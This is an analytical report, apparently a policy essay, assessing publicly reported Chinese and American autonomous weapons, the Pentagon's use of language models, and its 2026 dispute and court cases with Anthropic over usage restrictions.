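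Most of this evidence is newer than the Pentagon's, which dates from 2024. The PLA displayed new drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, and the state broadcaster CCTV showed two swarm trials in early 2026. The week-long Zhuhai Airshow opened on 7 December 2026, according to CGTN's *Star combat jets and cutting-edge gear roll in for Zhuhai Airshow* (2026). Exhibitors brought more than 3,000 pieces of equipment, about a tenth of them new to the public, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Showcases J-35A Stealth Fighter, Robot Wolf Swarms and Aero-Derivative Turbines* (2026).

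| System | What it is | Furthest stage with public evidence | What people reportedly still do | LLM reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FH-97A | Jet drone meant to fly with crewed fighters | Flight tests (2026) | Authorise attacks | No |
| Atlas | Swarm launched from trucks | Strike on a test range (March 2026) | One operator manages up to 96 drones | No |
| National University of Defense Technology swarm | More than 200 fixed-wing drones | Trial shown on television (January 2026) | One soldier sets the desired effect | No |
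| Robot wolves | Four-legged robots, some armed | Display (December 2026) | Not disclosed | No |
| P60, or CS/VP16B | Six-wheeled supply vehicle | Display (February 2025) | Can drive it by remote control | Yes, by a supplier |
| Giant uncrewed submarines | Vessels 35 to 45 metres long | Reported in the South China Sea (2025) | Not disclosed | No |

### Drones that fly with crewed fighters

The FH-97A could fly ahead of crewed fighters, extending their sensor coverage and carrying extra weapons. *China's FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* (Newdick, 2026) traces the design from a mock-up in 2021, through a major change in 2022, to what looks like a full-size aircraft at Zhuhai in 2026. Photographs also show one taking off from a runway, but Pentagon officials described the AI advertised in 2024 for such "loyal wingmen" as aspirational.

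Feihong, the state-owned maker, says the drone can detect and engage a target by itself once a human operator has authorised the action. Under the American rules, the drone would be semi-autonomous if the operator approves an attack on one particular aircraft, and autonomous if the operator approves an attack on any enemy fighter in an area. Feihong's claim could describe either case. The take-off photographs show that the drone can fly, but not that it can find a target or keep up with a crewed fighter.

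Other photographs from Zhuhai show the air force's insignia on the fuselage. Newdick thinks that if the markings are authentic, the air force may be evaluating the aircraft, a stage that comes before putting it into service. A similar drone sat under a tarpaulin in Beijing before the 2025 parade, but nobody has established that it was an FH-97.

CCTV also filmed two air force stealth drones at Zhuhai, one of which had appeared in the parade. *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (Liang, 2026) reports that Chinese viewers guessed they were loyal wingmen, reconnaissance aircraft or stealthy targets for air defence practice. Aviation Week's *China Unveils Fighter Concept For Crewed, Uncrewed Operations* describes two drones at the show, perhaps the same pair, as collaborative combat aircraft, the American term for loyal wingmen. People can't learn much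 about a drone's software from its appearance if they can't agree whether it is a weapon or a target.

News reports can make a display sound like a working system. *China displays swarm and strike drones at air show* (AsiaOne, 2026) mentions hybrid fighters at Zhuhai that can fly with or without pilots. But Fan and Liang saw only models, and a military expert they consulted described what the concept would achieve "if successfully realized" (*China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations*, 2026).

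*Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the maker of two larger combat drones, the CH-7 and CH-9, promised to bring "full-scale operational units" of both to the show. The phrase suggests working aircraft rather than mock-ups, but it doesn't establish that any PLA unit flies them.

Older Chinese combat drones are in service. The U.S. Department of Defense lists ten countries that China has supplied with strike-capable Caihong and Wing Loong drones. Crews normally fly aircraft of this kind from a ground station, so these sales are evidence that remote control works, not evidence of autonomy.

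### Swarms and the trucks that launch them

The fullest public demonstration of a Chinese swarm is CCTV's film of Atlas, a system made by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) describes three similar-looking targets on a test range. The system scouted the area, "autonomously identified" the command vehicle among them, and launched drones from a truck. One drone locked on to the vehicle and hit it.

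A truck carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, so launching them all takes about two minutes and twenty seconds. CCTV says the drones exchange information, adjust their positions to avoid collisions and correct for gusts of wind. One operator can manage up to 96 drones, or two truckloads. On a ten-minute flight, the operator would have about six seconds per drone, far too little to pilot them all. If the 96-drone figure is accurate, software must be doing nearly all the steering, navigation and coordination.

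The film is much weaker evidence that the swarm can choose targets. A system that picked at random would hit the right one of three targets a third of the time, and the film shows only one attempt. Someone must also have told the system to look for a command vehicle. CCTV's shot list includes a screen showing the "designated target", so an operator may have marked the vehicle before the attack. The film doesn't show the targets moving or anyone trying to jam the drones.

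*Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarises a more cautious assessment of Chinese swarms by CETC. The company wrote in September that China had fully mastered formation changes, path planning and task allocation for large groups of fixed-wing drones, but that developers were still exploring how a swarm should change its tactics against an opponent. Swarms also needed to get better at detecting small targets in cluttered surroundings, and mixed groups of air, ground and sea vehicles did not yet work well together. CETC complained that parts of the industry cared more about hype than results.

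These admissions are more credible than the boasts, because a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product. It may have wanted to encourage more research funding, but an outsider who watched the Atlas film would expect the same weaknesses.

CETC's engineers have gone further on television, claiming that their drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal", according to Hosford (2026), in *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion*. Hosford finds this somewhat credible because civilian Chinese firms have also announced breakthroughs in autonomous control, but those announcements are advertising too, so they are weak evidence. Drones without a signal could follow a plan loaded before launch, which requires little intelligence and would fail if the targets moved, or they could watch each other with cameras. In its September article, CETC wrote that swarms could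 already recover from interference, but it also listed resistance to jamming among the areas that still needed a breakthrough.

The second swarm belongs to the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. CCTV reported on 20 January 2026 that one soldier could control more than 200 of its drones (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026, *PLA Watch*). Algorithms allocate the tasks, and a drone can switch between scouting, distracting the enemy and attacking. The soldier specifies the desired result instead of piloting each drone, according to DroneXL (2026). A researcher at the university said the team had tested the drones under electromagnetic interference and that the drones could plan their own paths when jammed.

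The trial would answer the main doubt about Atlas if outsiders could check how strong the interference was and how many drones still completed their tasks. DroneXL took its account from an Indian broadcaster, which relied on a Hong Kong newspaper's coverage of a CCTV programme about the trial. The wide coverage is therefore not independent confirmation.

Neither swarm has a reported link to an LLM. CCTV credits Atlas's coordination to swarm-control algorithms, which people were studying long before chatbots. The nearest connection is a 2025 Beihang University patent filing, examined by Reuters, on using DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions against small, slow, low-flying aircraft.

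### Drones in PLA training

Exercises are better evidence of what troops can use than developers' trials, although state media choose which parts to show. On 4 January 2026, CCTV showed an exercise in which a navy unit playing the enemy used several attack drones to simulate waves of very low-altitude attacks on ships. The defenders responded with missiles and other interceptors. Morris and colleagues think the most important change is that the PLA now includes drone warfare in its annual training requirements instead of holding one-off exercises. The PLA also flies drones on real missions. In January, Taiwan reported that a Chinese reconnaissance drone had briefly entered the airspace of Pratas, an island Taiwan controls in the South China Sea.

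China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026), a video that the PLA released in August, shows army drones scouting and striking an uncrewed boat. It is unclear from the caption who found the boat or decided to attack it. A human pilot could have done both, as drone pilots do every day in Ukraine.

AVIC, the state-owned aircraft maker, displayed two cheaper attack drones at Zhuhai, the CS-200 and CS-500. They resemble the Iranian Shahed drones that Russia launches at Ukraine, and AVIC plans to build them in large numbers. The CS-200 carries 50 kilograms and the CS-500 carries 100. The Global Times, a state newspaper, claimed they could attack in autonomous swarms, but AsiaOne notes that some systems at the show were still prototypes and that others would need close links to sensors, communications and command networks. An attack drone of this type can fly to fixed coordinates without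 AI.

The PLA's command customs may limit autonomy as much as its technology does. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the PLA's own newspaper consider drone warfare too fast for the existing chain of command. They cited Delta, a Ukrainian system that shares battlefield information with front-line units. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves. If it won't trust a captain to order an attack, it may also be slow to trust software, though it might prefer software that always follows its instructions.

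### Armed ground robots

Norinco displayed a squad of "robot wolves" at Zhuhai in December 2026. They share a four-legged body, which different attachments turn into a scout, an engineering robot with mechanical arms, or a carrier for automatic rifles and rocket launchers. ChinaTechNews calls the squads autonomous, but a display in an exhibition hall can't show whether they can cross a battlefield or recognise an enemy.

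Chinese soldiers have at least trained with similar machines. Reuters found state media images of armed robot dogs from the company Unitree in military drills. China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) shows army troops training alongside robot dogs and small drones in August 2026, again without explaining who controlled them. A legged robot has to balance itself, as an autopilot keeps an aircraft level, but a soldier could still choose its route and fire its gun by remote control.

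Ground vehicles face obstacles that aircraft can fly over. In *Glimpse of a future robotic battlefield at Idex defence expo* (Tollast, 2025), defence consultant Sam Cranny-Evans says that both remote operators and automatic systems find it hard to judge whether broken ground hides a crater that could trap the vehicle. A vehicle that navigates with a three-dimensional map also has a problem if buildings on the map have been flattened. One solution is to let the vehicle drive itself on easy ground and have a person take over on difficult ground.

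### The P60 and DeepSeek

The clearest public claim that a Chinese military vehicle uses an LLM is about Norinco's P60. In October 2025, Reuters described it as "powered by DeepSeek" and able to carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Communist Party officials had praised it in press statements as an early example of how China was using DeepSeek to catch up with the United States militarily.

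According to Asia Times, the claim that the vehicle contains DeepSeek came from Landship, a self-driving company from Chongqing. On 27 February 2025, Landship announced that it had put DeepSeek and its own civilian self-driving software into a vehicle it called the Xingji P60. It said it had shown the vehicle earlier that month at IDEX, an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. Online footage shows the vehicle on Norinco's stand under the name CS/VP16B.

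A link between Landship and Norinco is plausible. The same engineers founded Landship and another self-driving company, IDriverPlus, which agreed in October 2024 to develop all-terrain rescue vehicles with a Norinco subsidiary.

Army Recognition's *China expands its Lynx family with the new CS/VP16B* describes the vehicle at the fair and doesn't mention DeepSeek or any other LLM. The vehicle has six wheels, weighs 2.4 tonnes and carries up to a tonne of supplies or two wounded soldiers. It can drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour, or an operator can control it from up to two kilometres away. Other versions carry machine guns, anti-tank missiles or rocket launchers, but this one is for transport, so the "combat-support operations" in the news reports are probably moving supplies and casualties.

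Landship's own schedule raises doubts about what was inside the vehicle in Abu Dhabi. With Huawei's help, the company published a paper on military uses of DeepSeek, and Asia Times lists its goals for 2025.

| Date in 2025 | Event or goal |
|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 17 to 21 February | Norinco shows the vehicle in Abu Dhabi |
| 27 February | Landship announces that the vehicle uses DeepSeek |
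| March (goal) | Run R1 on Huawei's MDC platform, to interpret language and assist decisions |
| April (goal) | Run a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model there, to interpret images and video |
| September (goal) | Test drones that use DeepSeek |
| December (goal) | Have the drones identify camouflaged targets |

The fair opened only four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, and R1 was due to run on Huawei's platform the following month. Landship may have installed an early version in time for the fair, connected the vehicle to a model running elsewhere, or added DeepSeek only afterward. It may also have announced a plan as if it had already carried it out. There appears to be no public record of the drone tests planned for September and December.

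DeepSeek is unlikely to be driving the P60. A model with 8 billion parameters on a typical robot computer would take at least two seconds to write a short plan, and at 50 kilometres an hour the vehicle travels about 28 metres in two seconds. Landship also had self-driving software before DeepSeek released R1. An LLM could more usefully interpret a spoken order, such as a request to collect two casualties from a farm, and pass the destination to the driving software.

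Landship's *DeepSeek 军用场景智能化应用白皮书* (2025), the paper with the schedule, likewise recommends using DeepSeek to analyse intelligence, plan operations and draft orders. It also claims that large models can recognise military targets more accurately. Landship wrote the paper to promote its services, so it is better evidence of what the company hoped to sell than of what the models can do.

Norinco has shown the P60 in public, and Landship has claimed that it contains DeepSeek, but neither has publicly shown DeepSeek doing any of the jobs that make up autonomy. The P60 might well use an LLM by now, since connecting one to existing driving software isn't especially difficult, as the drone experiments in California show. Even so, the LLM would be in a supply vehicle rather than a weapon that selects targets.

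### Uncrewed boats and submarines

China is building uncrewed submarines 35 to 45 metres long that displace 400 to 700 tons. In October 2026, observers filmed what appears to be a second ship for carrying them, unfinished and under tow near Guangzhou. *China's new drone mothership targets US undersea edge* (Honrada, 2026) estimates its length at 150 metres, compared with 205 for the first, and describes cradles and hangars for launching, recovering and repairing the submarines at sea. The article also links to a report that China had moved two of the submarines to the South China Sea by September 2025. Ships built specially to carry the submarines suggest, more strongly than a display model would, that the navy expects to use them regularly.

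These submarines probably need to navigate more autonomously than drones, because radio barely penetrates seawater and an operator can't steer them continuously. But the jobs Honrada thinks likely, such as watching the seabed, laying mines and disabling fixed sensors, mostly involve places planners can select in advance. Hunting enemy submarines would be much harder, because the vessel would have to tell a quiet submarine from a whale or a friendly boat. The carrier ship also weakens the submarines' main advantage, because an enemy who sees the ship on radar knows roughly where to look for them.

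*China "eroding" U.S. military subsea advantage* (Demarest, 2026) quotes a warning that China is advancing quickly in nuclear-missile submarines and uncrewed underwater vehicles. The warning concerns the speed of China's naval build-up, which could continue even if the vehicles only followed fixed routes.

*A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm* (Hively, 2026) reports that a Chinese team set a record in November with a swarm of 116 underwater drones. Coordinating that many machines under water is difficult, but the record attempt didn't involve an enemy. Chinese researchers also claimed in early 2025 to have built a drone that can leave a submarine, fly and return, though the U.S. Department of Defense repeats this only as a claim. There is even less evidence on armed uncrewed boats, and the uncrewed boat in the army's August video was the target.

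### How far the Pentagon's judgement still holds

The Pentagon's judgement that Chinese unmanned systems generally still depend heavily on people now looks out of date for flying and coordination, at least for the most advanced prototypes. Chinese developers have shown large swarms in flight on television since officials called advanced swarm manoeuvres aspirational. State media may have exaggerated the numbers or filmed only the successful attempts, but CETC's claim to have mastered formations and task allocation is fairly believable because it has admitted other weaknesses.

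The judgement is better supported for targets. The main public evidence against it is the Atlas film, which shows one hit on a test range with three targets. Feihong says a human has to authorise the FH-97A's attacks. Reuters reports that Chinese defence leaders have also publicly promised to keep weapons under human control, although that promise is easier to keep while the technology isn't ready.

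Nothing public contradicts the Pentagon's account of weapons in service. The drones and robot dogs in PLA training could all be working under close human control. But the PLA keeps its software secret, and footage would look much the same to outsiders whether a pilot or a computer had chosen the target. AsiaOne quotes a foreign defence executive who says rivals must at some point assume that the untested technology is "real, and dangerous". This is sensible advice for a military planner, who loses more by underestimating an enemy than by overestimating one, but it isn't evidence that the technology works.

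The progress since 2024 also has no visible connection to improvements in Chinese LLMs. Progress on the FH-97A came from engineers finishing the aircraft, and the swarms rely on specialised algorithms that the Pentagon had seen advertised before DeepSeek released R1.

The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) describes China's study of the Ukraine war as the most systematic by any outside power, but limited because China isn't fighting there. Chinese engineers have only trials and exercises to show them whether a new jammer defeats their drones, which Russian and Ukrainian engineers find out in combat.

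## Has the American lead produced better autonomous weapons?

There is little public evidence that the American lead in language models has produced better autonomous weapons. The US armed forces use these models mainly for office work and intelligence, and the uncrewed aircraft they are developing use other kinds of software to fly. The Pentagon also spent much of 2026 removing a leading American model from its systems because its developer would not permit every use the military wanted.

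### What the Pentagon uses language models for

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models. According to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the number of users had grown from 80,000 that December to 1.5 million in June 2026, or about 43 per cent of a workforce of 3.5 million. Google's Gemini was available first, and the Pentagon had added ChatGPT and Grok by the end of August.

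Most of the uses that officials describe are office tasks common to any large organisation. They are useful but have no direct effect on weapons. Members of the armed forces have used generative AI to write staff evaluations, award citations and records of counselling sessions. Michael said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on each, it would save 273,000 hours a year, or the work of about 130 full-time staff.

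The quality of a model may matter less than what it can connect to. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed official describes doing four hours' worth of government work in 20 minutes at home with Anthropic's Claude. On GenAI.mil, the official couldn't build agents or connect the models to email and other software. Access may vary, since a Pentagon team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, but it suggests that a PLA office with a slightly older but better-connected model could get more done than an American office.

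The Pentagon also uses commercial models on classified networks, and on 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies for "lawful operational use" there. One important system that uses these models is the Maven Smart System, which helps commands find objects of interest. Maven detects and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. This part of Maven's work is image recognition, and the project began in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. A language model can help Maven's users search and summarise what the system has found.

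By February 2026, the department had reported 378 uses of AI. GAO's examples include both automatic target recognition and AI agents, so readers cannot tell from the total how many involve LLMs.

### The software that flies American drones

The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles without a sailor choosing each target. Like Israel's Harpy drone, it works because its targets are easy to recognise.

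The Air Force's best-known autonomous programme is for collaborative combat aircraft, the American counterpart of China's loyal wingmen. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. In February 2026, the Air Force announced that it had connected Collins Aerospace's autonomy software to the General Atomics aircraft and Shield AI's Hivemind to Anduril's. Both pieces of software are specialised for flying and carrying out missions, and neither is an LLM.

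The Air Force owns the technical standard that connects the software to the aircraft, so it can change one without replacing the other. Engineers could use the same standard to add a language model, most plausibly to pass on a pilot's orders.

In 2023, American researchers used an AI trained by reinforcement learning to fly a modified F-16, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. The public evidence for China's comparable FH-97A consists largely of photographs and its maker's claims. The American tests may therefore mean that the United States is ahead of China in air combat autonomy, though a lead in language models would not explain that advantage.

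The clearest attempt to link LLMs to American drones is a $100 million prize contest that the Pentagon opened in January 2026. The Pentagon wanted software that would let a commander direct a mixed group of drones in plain language, including by voice. Bloomberg reported in February that OpenAI was supporting two entrants, but that its models would only turn commanders' words into digital instructions and would not fly the drones or choose targets.

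The Irvine experiments used the same division of work, with an autopilot doing the flying. The contest shows that the Pentagon wants to control swarms by voice, but a unit using voice control would be stronger evidence.

### A new command for drones

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

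The headquarters does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo dated 30 November with the following timetable.

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct them on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the command's purchasing and other powers with Congress |
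| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin operating |

A new command of this kind needs approval from Congress. If Congress doesn't act, the memo allows Hegseth to delegate powers he already has, so the command might start on time but with less authority than he wants.

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means American drones should cost less than what the enemy loses to them or spends on stopping them. This implies that the Pentagon sees its main obstacles as price, production and organisation, which better language models would do little to fix directly.

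The Pentagon launched a programme called Replicator in August 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. It had reportedly fielded only hundreds by the deadline, even though American companies led in language models throughout that period.

Former defence officials and contracting experts warned of waste, fraud and uncontrolled spending at the new command, according to an investigation by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They had the same concerns about Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare led by Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey. Anduril has an interest in the study's conclusions because it sells autonomous weapons.

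### Why the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

By early 2026, the Pentagon depended heavily on Anthropic's Claude for classified work. Michael later said that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute that followed.

Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These two conditions were all that remained of 25 pages of restrictions, according to ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times.

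Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology based on a later court opinion. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

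The Pentagon mainly argued that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use the supplier's software within the law. Michael also feared that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards or weights. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made Michael doubt that the software would keep working when troops needed it. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

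Amodei argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also said that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" to turn Claude off, and that the government was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety.

Each side had a reasonable concern. A commander can't plan an operation around software whose supplier might object, and a company that doubts its product is safe for a particular use has good reason not to sell it for that use. But the Pentagon could have addressed its concern by buying from another supplier. Calling Anthropic a supply chain risk also threatened the company's business with military contractors.

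### The Air Force's letter and its reversal

In mid-July, the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from all the software they used for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month, the contractors learned that they could disregard the instruction for now, according to the New York Times report that ChinaTechNews reposted as *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

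TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reports that Breaking Defense obtained a notice from the Air Force Research Laboratory that set the same deadline. The notice and the letter may have been part of one order. Neither is evidence that Claude was controlling a weapon, since a contractor could have used it to write or check code.

The Air Force could reinstate the order depending on the outcome in court, and the reprieve didn't stop the Pentagon from replacing Claude in its own classified systems. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all of Maven's work had moved months earlier, and that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had led the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, so he had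 a reason to present the change as an improvement.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Defense Department, kept using Anthropic's Mythos. It was testing the model as a tool for finding flaws in American military networks and breaking into foreign ones. A recently departed official said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". The government therefore made an exception where Anthropic's technology was hardest to replace.

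### Two laws and two court rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the courts reached different results.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the law governing the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
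| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasises that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Lin objected to the government's wider campaign, which included telling contractors they could not do unrelated business with Anthropic.

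The appeals court in Washington considered a broader definition of risk. The majority decided that a supplier with good motives could still "manipulate" a product under the 2018 law. It accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The military couldn't avoid this by keeping one version forever, because it would fall behind newer models. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

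Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate sabotage and deception, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation as a security threat.

The second designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

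### What the dispute cost

A military that can choose among several suppliers loses much less when one of them refuses its terms. The Pentagon needed more than six months to replace most of its classified uses of Claude, which is about the length of the American lead over China, but it kept that lead because it could switch to other leading American models. The strongest American model in CAISI's spring comparison came from OpenAI.

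Losing Claude probably did more harm to staff productivity and cyber work than to autonomous weapons. The public accounts identify no drone or missile that became less capable without it. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare might have mattered more later if engineers had wanted to use Claude to select targets.

Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred companies from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless they get approval first. The rule addresses Michael's fear of losing a model during an operation, but it could also slow ordinary improvements if companies have to wait for permission to make them.

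### Faster purchases and fewer people to check them

When the Pentagon has the right contracts and networks in place, it can adopt a new model quickly. One official told The New York Times that it had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of the commercial release. At that speed, headquarters software would keep almost all of the American lead over China. A weapon takes longer because someone has to test it against an enemy who adapts, and the Pentagon has been cutting the staff who oversee such tests.

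In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route for prototypes and early fielding. The office's staff warned that the armed forces could use such routes to avoid tests required by law. GAO concluded that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if its staff shortages continued.

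The office for responsible AI is also short of staff. It provides guidance on making the department's AI safe and trustworthy, which the armed forces and agencies carry out. GAO's October 2026 report found that only three of the office's ten authorised positions were filled as of February. The ten included an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation that had moved the Pentagon's main AI office under Michael. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, one of the main AI office's leaders, said the move was helping it work much faster.

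The Pentagon council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during that time that the council could have helped with. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage.

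GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Nine had at least begun to set up oversight bodies. But the Marine Corps reported that tools for checking AI were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. The Air Force's problem comes partly from relying on closed American models. PLA engineers can examine the weights of an open model, although they may know just as little about its training data.

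## How much does a narrower gap add to Chinese combat power?

A narrower gap in language models probably helps Chinese cyber operations and planning more than Chinese drones, at least for the next few years. Analysts disagree about this because they have different views of what holds the PLA back. Some expect better civilian models to produce better weapons soon. Others think that training and command are the real limits, that production matters more than model quality, or that the gap matters mainly away from the battlefield. Several hold more than one of these views.

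### Better civilian models, better weapons

Elbaum makes the clearest case for expecting quick military gains, arguing that distillation erodes the Pentagon's advantage. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, by researchers at the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American institute, also says that the PLA benefits from a strong civilian AI industry.

In *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, the CSET analysts who studied PLA tenders, describe China's rapid push to bring AI into its armed forces. They accept that state media may oversell new uncrewed vehicles but conclude that the PLA is delivering. They cite, for example, its development of drone swarms that can identify and track an enemy and coordinate attacks.

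Drone swarms are weak evidence that better language models produce better weapons, because the known Chinese swarms run on specialised algorithms. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports one Taiwan-based analyst's view that China may have overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms. If so, China overtook it while Chinese language models were still months behind.

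The order of events also counts against a close link. According to NBR, PLA researchers think AI in unmanned systems already exists, while AI for battlefield command is a distant next step. LLMs are much better suited to command work than to flying, so if the PLA's progress came mainly from LLMs, command software should have come first.

Elbaum could reply that the past is a poor guide, since China has had good reasoning models only since early 2025 and weapons take years to develop. Vision-language-action models may eventually make what a drone can do depend more on general AI progress. But they have to fit on a small computer, and a narrower gap between the largest models doesn't remove that constraint.

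### Which side fields a capability first?

Even if better models do lead to better weapons, the country with the better model may not field the weapon first. With L for the lag and F for the months each country's armed forces need to field a model, the earlier formula for the lead in service becomes:

American lead in service = L + F(China) − F(US)

Suppose L is 8 months, F(China) is 24 and F(US) is 36. The fielding times are invented. An American company releases a model in month 0, and the US armed forces have it in a weapon in month 36. A Chinese company releases an equally capable model in month 8, and the PLA has that model in a weapon in month 32. The formula gives 8 + 24 − 36 = −4, so China is first by four months.

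| Case (all fielding times invented) | L | F(China) | F(US) | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, as above | 8 | 24 | 36 | China, by 4 months |
| Same weapon, narrower gap | 6 | 24 | 36 | China, by 6 months |
| Same weapon, PLA as slow as the Pentagon | 8 | 36 | 36 | United States, by 8 months |
| PLA starts from an American open-weight model | 0 | 24 | 36 | China, by 12 months |
| Headquarters software | 8 | 3 | 3 | United States, by 8 months |
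| Headquarters software, narrower gap | 6 | 3 | 3 | United States, by 6 months |

Cutting two months from China's lag in AI models helps it as much as cutting two months from the PLA's fielding time. The lag is only about six to eight months on CAISI's overall measure, so for a weapon that takes years to field, China can save far more time in testing and purchasing. For headquarters software, the lag may account for most of the difference between when the US and China field it.

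There appear to be no published measurements of F for either country. Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure* quotes researchers who think American purchasing has long "moved at a glacial pace", although Congress and the White House have tried to speed it up. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that slow the adoption of AI. Steckler finds that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data. Probasco and colleagues found many Chinese deadlines of three to six months, but those were probably for prototypes. A prototype that works in six months may need years of more work before troops can rely on it, so F(China) could be as long as F(US).

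The formula also assumes that engineers choose a model at the start and keep it. If they can replace the model in a finished drone, as with the planner in *PEACE*, a slow aircraft programme doesn't make the model out of date. F would then be only the time needed to install and test the new model, and the American lead could return.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. OpenAI's models gained roughly 460 points on CAISI's scale in the eight months before GPT-5.5. At that pace, a four-month lead equals about 230 points, which means the newer model would complete about 79 per cent of tasks that the older one completes half the time. If models improved twice as fast, the same four-month lead would raise that to about 93 per cent.

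In a direct contest, only that difference matters. If two AI systems plan moves against each other, the Chinese system can be far better than last year's and still lose because the American one has improved more. By then, having been the first to field an earlier level of ability wouldn't help much.

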